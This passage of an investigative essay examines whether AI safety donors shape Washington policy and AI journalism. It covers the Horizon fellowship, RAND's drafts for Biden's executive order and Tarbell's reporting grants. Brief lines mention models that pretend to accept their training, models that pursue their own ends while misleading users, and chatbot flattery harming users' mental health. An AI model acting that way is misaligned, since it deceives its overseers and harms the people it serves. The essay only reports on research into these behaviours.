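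Funding may also become less concentrated as new donors arrive. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit tied to the company, plans to spend at least $1 billion on all its causes in 2026. Much of the other new money would come from people who own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Bull Moose Project expects tens of billions of dollars from them alone. The field would then depend less on Moskovitz, but much of it would rely on fortunes made from two AI companies whose systems some of the grantees examine.

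### What the money buys

"Propaganda money" is a poor description of the whole sum, as a few of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants show. The biggest of these, which TNW found in the grant records, funds Redwood Research. The others went to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tries to make advanced AI more trustworthy; the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank; and the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a training course. Longterm Wiki's pages on these three recipients reproduce the grant records.

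| Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $36.6 million | Keeping AI systems under control; studying models that only pretend to accept their training | Research |
| FAR.AI | $28.7 million over three years | More technical researchers, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance team | Research and policy |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million over two years | General support | Policy |
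| ARENA | $1.0 million | Teaching engineering skills for technical safety jobs | Technical training |

The four grants total about $78 million. Research and technical training account for 48%, and the think tank for 15%. The other 37% went to FAR.AI in a single grant that covers both laboratory work and a governance team. The technical share of the total could be from 48% to 85%, depending on how one divides the FAR.AI grant.

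None of the four grants is for advertising or a public campaign. But four is a small sample, since the *Bulletin* counts 226 public grants in Coefficient Giving's yearly total. Large grants to research groups are also easier to find than small ones to writers or film-makers, so this selection probably makes the funder's giving look more technical than it is.

Some funding for communications is listed under headings that do not mention it. Grantable's *Building Capacity to Address Risks from Transformative AI Grant* reproduces a call for proposals for field-building work. The call covers projects that contribute to public discussion of AI's possible effects, both good and bad, as well as events that create professional networks. The grant to ARENA, which teaches engineering, also came from the funder's capacity-building programme, so it would be wrong to count the whole programme as either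 publicity or education.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The spending brought people into the field who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Donors only recently began paying online video-makers to reach the general public, so for most of the period that Weiss-Blatt's totals cover, they were mainly trying to convince experts and officials. Accusers are entitled to object to this influence, but it does not fit Sacks's account of public opinion.

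In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy official who works on AI policy grants credited most concrete progress, including government AI safety institutes and controls on chip exports, to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. He did not think "splashy public communications" had produced these results, although he allowed that writing about AI risk had influenced many of the people involved. He has some reason to rate the quiet work highly, since his organisation paid for a good deal of it.

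### The funder's account

In its 2025 appeal, Coefficient Giving described itself and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to recognise that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable. It said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller, independent fund, had already been paying for some of that research.

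The appeal was also meant to attract new donors, so the funder had an obvious reason to stress how much they could do. It claimed that it could usually direct outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the next grant Good Ventures would make, but that figure is the funder's judgement of its own recommendations. Its admission that funding is concentrated is easier to believe, because it helps the funder's critics as much as it helps the appeal.

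According to the appeal, Good Ventures turns down some opportunities that Coefficient Giving's staff consider outstanding. Its one example is that some conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy "may not be a good fit". The appeal presents this partly as a matter of credibility, since a group on the right benefits from donors who are recognisably on the right, just as a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. The example gives the accusers' partisan complaint some support. A refusal also matters more when one foundation supplies most of a field's money, because a rejected applicant has few other places to go. Staff have said that other donors will pay for right-of-centre work and that the shortage is of good proposals, but some people inside the movement dispute this.

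Many of the leading grantees are uncomfortable with the arrangement too. Coefficient Giving reported that these groups want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. A group that sets its limit at half can accept one dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it raises elsewhere.

Having more donors does not necessarily mean that more people decide where the money goes. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 other donors who give significant amounts to AI safety, so a grant from one of them may have started as a recommendation from its staff. Counting grants by who paid for them could therefore understate Coefficient Giving's influence. However, the donors are free to refuse, and staff say the donors turn down most of the recommendations they receive.

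Coefficient Giving replies to people alarmed by the sums that AI safety is "profoundly underfunded", and notes that climate receives about 20 times as much. The comparison does show that a billion dollars over a decade is modest by the standards of large philanthropic causes. Whether AI safety gets too little depends on how dangerous AI is, which is disputed. The comparison also doesn't address the complaint about concentration, because a field that receives little money from the public or from government is easier for one rich couple to dominate.

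The claim that a few donors pay for most of the work is therefore true of independent AI safety groups. By the *Bulletin*'s figures, Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of their philanthropic funding, and two or three other funders supply most of the rest. This doesn't mean that donors fund every group that warns about AI. Weiss-Blatt herself describes Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, as a loosely organised band of volunteers outside the donor-funded network.

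### Shared funding and a common plan

Many American biologists depend on grants from the National Institutes of Health, but this does not mean they are working to a joint plan. They apply separately, compete for the same money and publish criticisms of one another. AI safety groups with a common donor could be in much the same position. The comparison is imperfect, since a private foundation answers to fewer people than a public agency and can favour a point of view more openly. But anyone who accuses the groups of coordinating still has to show that they planned something together.

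People who work on AI safety disagree about a great deal, including what should happen to AI. Campos and Schiff describe two camps. One wants to keep developing language models until the models can do safety research themselves. The other expects that approach to fail and wants to pause advanced development until a technical solution is in sight. People in the field also disagree about whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do more good than harm.

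The largest donor has not been able to settle these arguments, even about its own grants. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and some people in the field say this helped the company speed up dangerous technology. Others, including Moskovitz, reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant may have led the company to give safety more weight in its plans. A coordinated movement would be unlikely to argue in public over whether its main funder had made the danger worse.

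A funder can nonetheless make a field more uniform without giving anyone instructions. Its staff will tend to choose applicants who find the same arguments convincing as they do. Those applicants hire people like themselves and train the next group of applicants. After ten years, many organisations may sound alike. Campos and Schiff report that critics have called AI safety a "near-monoculture", and they trace this partly to a shared intellectual culture that predates Open Philanthropy's money. This is a serious criticism of the field, because people who share assumptions are likely to miss the same mistakes, but it is different from the claim that they act under a common plan.

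The Future of Life Institute's $500,000 grant to the Center for Humane Technology is better evidence for the accusers than a long list of groups that happen to share a donor, because it documents a major funder's attempt to make different groups' messages more alike. Weiss-Blatt quotes the grant's stated purpose, which was policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk community" ("X-risk" is short for existential risk). But this was one grant, and its stated purpose does not show whether any group changed what it said. The grant also suggests that the messages were not very cohesive to begin with.

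## Did funded fellows and think tanks set Washington's agenda?

For most of the past decade the donors were trying to persuade experts and officials, so if their money set anyone's agenda, the evidence should be in Washington. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which Politico published on 13 October, Brendan Bordelon (2023) made the first detailed case that it had. He described a network of Open Philanthropy grantees in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks who were steering policymakers towards the risk of extinction. The critics he quoted, who had little in common with Andreessen or Sacks, wanted rules for the AI systems already in use and complained that the donors were drawing attention away from the harm those systems were doing.

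### How the fellowship worked

Much of the article is about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that helps people who understand AI or biotechnology move into government. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had earlier helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He found there that technical experts with no policy experience were risky to hire, and that few programmes trained them. Open Philanthropy provided nearly $3 million for a first group of fellows in 2022, before Horizon was a separate organisation.

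Zwetsloot explained the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how Washington makes policy. They then talk to offices that might want them. If both sides agree to a match, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full time for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year plus help with health insurance, and junior fellows, mostly recent graduates, earned $70,000. The federal Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay salaries this way, so the host gets a specialist without using its own budget.

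Horizon's programme was new, but it had already placed fellows in influential offices. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to help him write AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a government licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

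It is harder to say how much of this Moskovitz and Tuna paid for. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, of which $11.8 million came from Good Ventures. Another $17.7 million or so came through charities that manage giving accounts for other people, and the filings do not name those people. The couple's share could therefore be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the total.

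### The think tanks

CSET depended on the same donors more openly. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million around its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021, together almost all of its funding. RAND, which had received its two Open Philanthropy grants that spring, is much larger and has many other clients.

Bordelon described the smaller grant as money for research into existential risk from AI, which seems to be partly a misreading. The grant came from a programme called "Potential risks from advanced AI", but Open Philanthropy said that Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had used the money to start a technology policy training programme and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Still, Open Philanthropy presumably hoped the work would bear on AI risk, since it made the grant under that programme.

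The article's clearest example of someone trying to change the law came from RAND. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist there, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted privacy because the plan was unfinished. Policy experts ordinarily send drafts to congressional staff, but the request for secrecy made it look worse.

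### What Bordelon showed and what he inferred

Bordelon established who paid the fellows, where they worked and how close they were to decisions. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 showed at least two of them, and Open Philanthropy's website said fellows' work would include drafting legislation. But he did not identify any clause, vote or speech that a fellow had brought about. Young's office told him its fellow had little to do with AI policy. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

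The headline's claim that the network "took over Washington" is therefore an inference from where people worked. The claim quickly grew stronger as others repeated it. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's public website.

Bordelon's follow-up on 30 December, circulated as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, tried to show the effect on Washington's thinking. More than half a dozen AI and biosecurity researchers told him that the money was distorting the debate. One, whom he did not name, blamed repetition, "the object permanence of having that messaging constantly in your face". As a result, this researcher said, much of Washington now assumed that AI threatened humanity's survival without asking whether it did.

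That is plausible, but it is one person's impression, and Bordelon offered no survey of officials or comparison of their beliefs before and after. The researcher asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding, and others asked for it to avoid retaliation from groups tied to effective altruism. Anonymity makes the claim harder to check. The requests also suggest that some specialists thought criticising the main funder could damage their careers, which is a drawback of concentrated funding whether or not the funder would have punished them.

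Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, speaking on the record, alleged more specifically that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed researchers to present problems as catastrophic, explicitly to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats began long before its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, and that the funder had never paid it to study existential risks. If Connell is right, the prospect of grants changed what researchers wrote without anyone at Open Philanthropy having to ask.

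The same article contains much evidence that repetition was failing. The anonymous researcher thought scary talk could hold policymakers' attention for only so long if they could do nothing about it. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, had heard that the activists "were having trouble getting through" because they asked for huge changes. At a screening in the Capitol, a Future of Life Institute director urged Representative Ted Lieu to restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, but Lieu was noncommittal. Representative Valerie Foushee dismissed talk of human extinction as a science-fiction distraction.

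Rounds is a useful case because his office had a Horizon fellow. He told reporters that the thought of AI being used in biological warfare kept him up at night, a common worry among effective altruists. But he refused to significantly slow American companies while Chinese ones raced ahead. He may have picked up the fear from his fellow, a briefing or a newspaper, but he did not accept the policy that the network's critics expected to follow from it.

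### Extinction and present harms

Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley who studies how AI can harm marginalised communities, told Bordelon that the network's fixation was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She worried that lawmakers would neglect biased systems, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Other regulators and advocates worried about lost jobs. Raji also feared that licensing would entrench the biggest companies, an objection that many opponents of regulation share.

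Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that the two concerns might compete because Congress rarely focuses on technology for long. People who care about the issue may get only one chance to pass a law. If a senator uses that chance to regulate hypothetical future systems, there would be no chance left to regulate the software that screens job applicants today.

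RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time. That is true of analysts, but it does not address Venkatasubramanian's point about Congress. Lieu's experience gives the critics some support. He said "very few" of the people lobbying him asked for rules on facial recognition because of bias, and he thought they should. A coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union held a briefing on civil rights and AI in September 2023, but Raji said the other side's money and organisation left it badly outmatched.

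One cause can have stronger lobbying than another without displacing it. The best test is Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 30 October 2023, because experts with ties to Open Philanthropy helped to write it. Safety came first among its eight principles, but the others included workers' interests, civil rights and privacy, so the order covered both agendas. Causes compete more for time on the Senate floor than for space in an order, but Congress did not pass a law about extinction either. The best-known AI-related law it had passed by the end of 2025, the Take It Down Act, addresses a present harm, the publication of sexual images, including deepfakes, without the subject's consent.

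Raji's complaint is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. Both believe that rich donors distorted the debate, but she thinks the distortion spared AI companies from rules they need now, while he thinks it threatened them with unnecessary ones.

### The replies

Horizon and its funder, Open Philanthropy, answered mainly by denying control. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said it took no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows, even while it was incubating the programme. Zwetsloot said Horizon pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon would refuse money from any donor who seemed to want particular policy outcomes. Congressional offices gave similar answers. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior staff, and the House Science Committee said its fellow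 advanced the committee's priorities.

In August 2022 Open Philanthropy was still telling prospective applicants that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though on the same page it welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. By the time Bordelon looked, Horizon's description no longer included the line about shared interests. The 2022 wording makes it likely that the first applicants leaned toward the funder's views, but it does not prove that Horizon screened anybody.

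The fellows' later record looks more mixed. By autumn 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken some. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and a few had published essays against its apocalyptic arguments.

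The ethics complaint is stronger than the complaint about control. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, former board chair of Congress's ethics office, wanted full disclosure. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a friendly foundation. Horizon's rules about donors do not really answer this objection, because an office that benefits from a free expert still owes the public an explanation of who is paying.

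The practice was not new. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, had already criticised an arrangement in which the charity of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid staff in Biden's science office. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also run fellowships in Congress. Both supporters and critics of Horizon told Bordelon that such programmes flourish because Washington has too few staff who understand technology. Zwetsloot said he hoped government would one day employ enough experts of its own to make Horizon unnecessary. Until then, an office that turns down fellows funded by philanthropists may have to rely on company lobbyists for technical advice.

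### What became of the proposals

If the network had set the agenda, its main proposals should have done well. The table lists the federal proposals most clearly tied to the network and what had happened to each by the end of 2025.

| Proposal | Tie to the network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for developing advanced AI | RAND's Matheny and Alstott recommended them; Blumenthal, who had a Horizon fellow, proposed them with Senator Josh Hawley | Congress never passed them |
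| Reports to government on powerful models and their safety tests | RAND staff helped draft Biden's order | Began in 2023; Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| A federal centre for testing AI models | An Open Philanthropy official credited years of quiet policy work | Biden's Commerce Department set it up; Trump's renamed it and kept it |
| Limits on selling advanced chips to China | A former CSET director helped design them in the White House | Began in 2022; Trump withdrew Biden's last and broadest rule but kept older limits |
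| GAIN AI Act, giving American buyers priority for advanced chips | Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, had hosted a Horizon fellow | The Senate put it in a defence bill; the final law left it out |

None of these became an act of Congress. The successes came through the executive branch, where a few well-placed experts can have a lot of influence and the next president can undo their work.

RAND's part in Biden's order is the best evidence of influence. Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and his colleagues had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for the section on safety. Matheny had told colleagues that October that RAND's analysis "informed" a forthcoming executive action, while a spokesperson described the contribution more modestly as initial recommendations for some provisions. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted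 Cruz counted six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress, found all six in the order, and demanded RAND's records. He was careless in places. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said that Matheny sat on the trust that helps govern Anthropic, although VentureBeat had reported that Matheny left it at the end of 2023. But the overlap between the recommendations and the order is substantial, and it supports the limited charge that donors paid for a think tank's work on AI and that its staff helped write federal policy.

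Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a further gift of $10.5 million in the month Biden signed the order. RAND's experts were presumably already working on the order by then, though the timing looks bad. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $14 million for biosecurity and, later, $6 million for its technology and security centre. Matheny again had discretion over the money.

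The chip controls are weaker evidence of donor influence than they first appear. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny, while working in the Biden White House, recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET, where he had run AI and cybersecurity work. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the controls. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so donors were not paying for his government work. He told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. National security hawks also wanted to keep the best chips from China, and they might well have secured the controls without CSET.

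Banks's bill is even weaker evidence that fellows set the agenda. His office did not say whether its fellow had worked on it, and a senator worried about China would have reason to favour American buyers without an effective altruist suggesting it. By November 2025 Transformer was reporting that the bill's prospects were poor. By December the network's opponents largely set the White House's agenda on AI. That month Trump signed an order against state AI laws. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, it directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge them in court.

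After Trump returned, the White House lost staff as well as policies. By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 White House staff worked on biological security, a priority that Open Philanthropy had funded for years. Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the team then shrank rapidly, and that at times nobody there worked on the subject full time.

### Washington in 2026

Then the Trump administration began to reverse itself. In May 2026 Fortune described it as close to adopting many of the Biden-era policies it had scorned. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had helped talk the president out of signing one version of the order. He signed another in June. According to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, it asks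 companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Unlike the reporting rules in Biden's order, this review is voluntary.

Funded fellows probably don't explain the change. In Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the main actors are Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. They became involved after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose skill at cyberattacks alarmed them. Treasury had done little on AI policy six months earlier. Politico Pro's *Washington's Fight Over Advanced AI* likewise attributes bipartisan calls for stronger oversight to hacking incidents involving the companies' own models. The administration disliked the network and owed it nothing, but it had moved some way towards the network's position because of what the technology could do.

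That shift also increased demand for the people Horizon trains. In June, Horizon launched a second fellowship to move experienced specialists into federal offices as quickly as possible, and it has another for the Energy Department's programme to use AI in science. In August it was due to hold a careers workshop in Washington with the Foundation for American Innovation, according to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). The foundation's executive director, Zach Graves, was one of the people mocking effective altruists in Bordelon's second article.

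The original fellowship has grown and now pays better. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the call for the 2027 group. Base salaries run from $78,000 for junior fellows, whom Horizon places only in think tanks, to $130,000 for ordinary fellows and at least $190,000 for a new senior grade. Host organisations still direct the fellows' work. Horizon counts more than 100 fellows and alumni, and says that over 90% of the alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government. That figure is Horizon's own, but Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation written for donors, found that everyone who had finished by then had stayed in such work. Some alumni now work at the Department of War, which was posting slogans against effective altruism in September. Counting only current fellows understates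 the programme's reach, because most of its influence, if it has much, will come from people whose salaries the donors no longer pay.

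## Did grants to journalists tilt AI news coverage?

The donors who paid for policy fellows in Washington also pay for reporters. The best-known recipient is the nonprofit Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Cillian Crosson founded it in 2022 after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator with roots in effective altruism.

Tarbell's main programme works much like Horizon's. Fellows train for three months, mostly online, and then spend nine months in a newsroom, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Hosts have included CBS News, Time, MIT Technology Review, Bloomberg, The Guardian and NBC News. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tech Jobs for Good's *The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism Jobs* lists pay of $75,000 to $135,000 for the next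 group. Because Tarbell pays the fellows, editors have an obvious reason to accept them. NBC took on its fellow about a month before it announced major layoffs.

Tarbell also makes grants for individual reporting projects, supports senior writers through residencies, and publishes the newsletter Transformer. Its newest programme, which funds whole news organisations, is much larger than its reporting grants. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that the first award was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. NPR will get a separate $250,000.

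Tarbell gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, and depends on it even more heavily than independent AI safety groups do as a whole. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26.0 million in donations since 2022, with 89% from Coefficient Giving, 8% from Jaan Tallinn, and about 0.6% ($150,000) from the Future of Life Institute.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

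That small donation caused the first public fight over Tarbell. In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had issued legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute. As Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the story's author was a Tarbell fellow and that the institute helped fund Tarbell. NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

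The Washington Examiner had already described the disclosure, but the account of the complaint comes from Tani, Semafor's media editor. By Tani's account, OpenAI was frustrated by who had paid for the story, not by the story itself. OpenAI declined to comment. Crosson treated the complaint as real and accused the company of trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings".

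OpenAI had a fair point about disclosure, because readers should know if an organisation in a story helps to fund the group that pays the reporter. But the Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) describes the institute's $150,000 as support for reporting grants to established journalists, a different programme from the fellowship. Money for one programme can free up money for another, but a donor of this size would have had little influence over Tarbell, let alone over NBC.

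### The price of a story

In 2026, The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* alleged that Tarbell pays journalists reporting grants averaging more than $7,600 per article, and up to $20,000, to make AI look like a "slow-motion apocalypse".

The upper figure is correct. CASW's *Tarbell Grants for AI Journalism*, a notice from an American association that supports science writing, quotes Tarbell's offer of $1,000 to $20,000. The average is less certain, because The Dossier attributes it to Tarbell's public accounting without showing the calculation. It is plausible, since it falls near the middle of the $1,000 to $15,000 range that Tarbell offered in 2025, but it has no independent confirmation. Amuse on X's *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It* only repeats The Dossier's number.

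Even if the average is right, "per article" is misleading. A grant can cover any reporting cost, including the journalist's time (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). It can also pay for more than one article. For example, Tarbell supported MIT Technology Review's *Power Hungry*, a package of stories about AI and energy. Amuse on X compares the average with a reporter's monthly pay, but an investigation can take several months.

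A $7,600 grant would not be unusual either. The Fund for Investigative Journalism (2024) was offering up to $10,000 for a full investigation, although Tarbell's maximum is now twice that. The total was also modest. Tarbell Center planned to give out $350,000 in reporting grants in 2025, enough for about 46 grants of $7,600.

### Choosing whom to pay

Who gets the grants matters more than their size. A funder can influence the news without changing a word of any article, by deciding which journalists can afford to write. Amuse on X calls this "selection power" and compares it to a rich patron who never tells a painter what to paint but commissions only painters whose taste he shares, so the galleries fill with one kind of picture. The Dossier makes the same argument about Tarbell's grants, noting that a panel judges the applications and that Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree.

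This is the accusers' best argument about journalism. It doesn't require a corrupt reporter or a secret instruction, and promises of editorial independence don't rebut it.

Tarbell's own documents give the charge some support. In an appeal for donations, Tarbell Center gave journalists' scepticism about "societal-scale risks" from AI as one reason newsrooms were likely to cover the subject with too little urgency. It wanted every major newsroom to have a team that understood those risks. Tarbell Center has also advertised the fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it lists AI safety among its interests. The Future of Life Institute gave its money for reporting on "current & future harms from AI" rather than on AI in general.

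The 2026 call for reporting proposals listed six areas: accountability of the leading AI companies, policy and politics, explainers and analysis, governments and militaries, effects on labour, and developments in China. The list does not include extinction. It also does not include medicine, science or any other field in which AI might do good, though a reporter could propose a favourable story as an explainer.

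Tarbell's own newsletter, Transformer, also has a declared outlook. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* lists among its core views that there is a chance AI could pose "significant societal-scale risks". According to the same document, Transformer's work does not reflect the views of Tarbell, its other grantees or its fellows, so those views are weak evidence about how Tarbell chooses among proposals.

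The Amuse on X writer tried to test the argument by applying for a Tarbell grant. He regards AI as an industrial revolution, and wrote that a rejection would show Tarbell was buying a viewpoint. One rejection could not show that, because Tarbell might turn him down for lacking the right experience or because other proposals were better. GFMD, an organisation that supports journalism, notes that Tarbell tends to fund only people who have already written at least one piece like the one they propose.

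A proper test would need both the rejected and the successful applications. Editors with different views of AI could rate the proposals for quality without knowing which had won. If proposals for hopeful stories lost more often than equally good proposals for alarming ones, that would confirm the selection argument, at least for the grants. The judges' scores would show whether Tarbell's staff favored one side when breaking ties. For the fellowship, researchers could compare fellows' stories with those of colleagues on the same desk. No such study appears to exist, but Tarbell could make one possible by opening its records to outside researchers.

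### What the funded stories are about

The table groups six published stories based on their headlines and descriptions. The Tarbell Center chose the three grant-funded projects as examples for donors, and the three stories by fellows were mentioned in press coverage of the fellowship.

| Story | Outlet | Support | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapons company Anduril's ambitions in Britain | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico | Grant | Company conduct |
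| AI's demand for energy | MIT Technology Review | Grant | Data centres |
| How to evaluate the safety of AI models | Le Monde | Grant | AI safety testing |
| OpenAI's legal threats against its critics | NBC News | Fellow | Company conduct |
| A Chinese firm's gains in research efficiency from AI | South China Morning Post | Fellow | Benefits of AI |
| Flattery by AI models and its effect on mental health | South China Morning Post | Fellow | Harm to users |

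None of the six stories is mainly about extinction, although an article on safety testing might mention it. Two are about company conduct, one is about data centres, and none is about jobs or fraud. One is favourable to AI. Six stories chosen by other people cannot show what Tarbell typically funds, but they do show that it has funded a wider range of work than "doomer dispatch" suggests.

The Washington Examiner looked at far more of the fellows' work. It reviewed articles by the 2025 group and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Its examples included chatbots and self-harm, leaks of sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, and the energy that data centres use. Only one subject it listed, models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close to the fear of losing control of AI. It found only "a handful" of stories about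 positive uses. The newspaper did not publish a count for each topic, so the proportions are unknown.

Its description suggests that fellows' coverage was mostly critical of AI but rarely about the end of the world. The fellows covered several subjects, such as bias and misinformation, that Deborah Raji feared effective altruist money would push aside.

An accuser could reply that a story about a chatbot and self-harm builds support for regulation even if it never mentions extinction. That may be true, but it does not show that the story ran because of the grant. The Washington Examiner itself points out that negative headlines attract more readers, so any editor has a reason to publish such stories without a donor's help. Either selection by Tarbell or ordinary news judgement could explain the low number of favourable stories.

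The record gives less support to the Dossier's further claim that the funding serves Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. Tani found that some fellows' stories were positive about AI and that others were critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

It is also unclear how much a programme of this size could tilt AI news as a whole. In another appeal, the Tarbell Center estimated that there were only a few dozen full-time AI reporters. If so, 16 fellows in a year would be a large addition to the beat. But Tarbell had a reason to make the shortage sound severe, and reporters who cover business, politics or education also write about AI.

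Coefficient Giving has also funded journalism directly. In June 2025, under its old name, it gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left publication, for work on progress and economic growth. The Washington Examiner noted that The Argument later ran an article in favour of letting people sue AI companies and a positive review of a book that warns of human extinction. The grant's stated subject was not AI, so any influence on those pieces would have come through the choice of which outlet to fund.

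### Independence and disclosure

Tarbell and the newsrooms have mostly answered the charge that donors control what reporters write. Crosson told Tani that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications, said her organisation had no part in decisions about coverage. She was previously executive editor of Time, which has hosted four fellows. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said fellows work under the newsrooms' own editors, but would not speak on the record.

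There is no evidence that any of this is false, but it only partly answers the selection argument. Editors who do not work for Tarbell decide what to publish, so Tarbell's preferences alone don't determine what appears. But those editors can only choose among stories that reporters have had the time and money to pursue.

Tani thought editors should hesitate before taking reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view, particularly when trust in the media is so low. Semafor itself had taken a Tarbell fellow but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

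The Dossier objects that readers of a funded story cannot tell that a megadonor's foundation is behind it. The disclosure line it quotes names Tarbell but not Coefficient Giving, so readers have to look up who funds Tarbell. Transformer is more open, naming Coefficient Giving as its main funder and promising to disclose the relationship when it writes about its funders.

Smaller ties can be harder to spot. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell. In explaining why, he wrote that several of its journalists had approached him for articles, and he praised their accuracy and critical questions. By the standard NBC eventually applied, a Tarbell-funded article that quotes him should mention the donation.

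### Other grants to newsrooms

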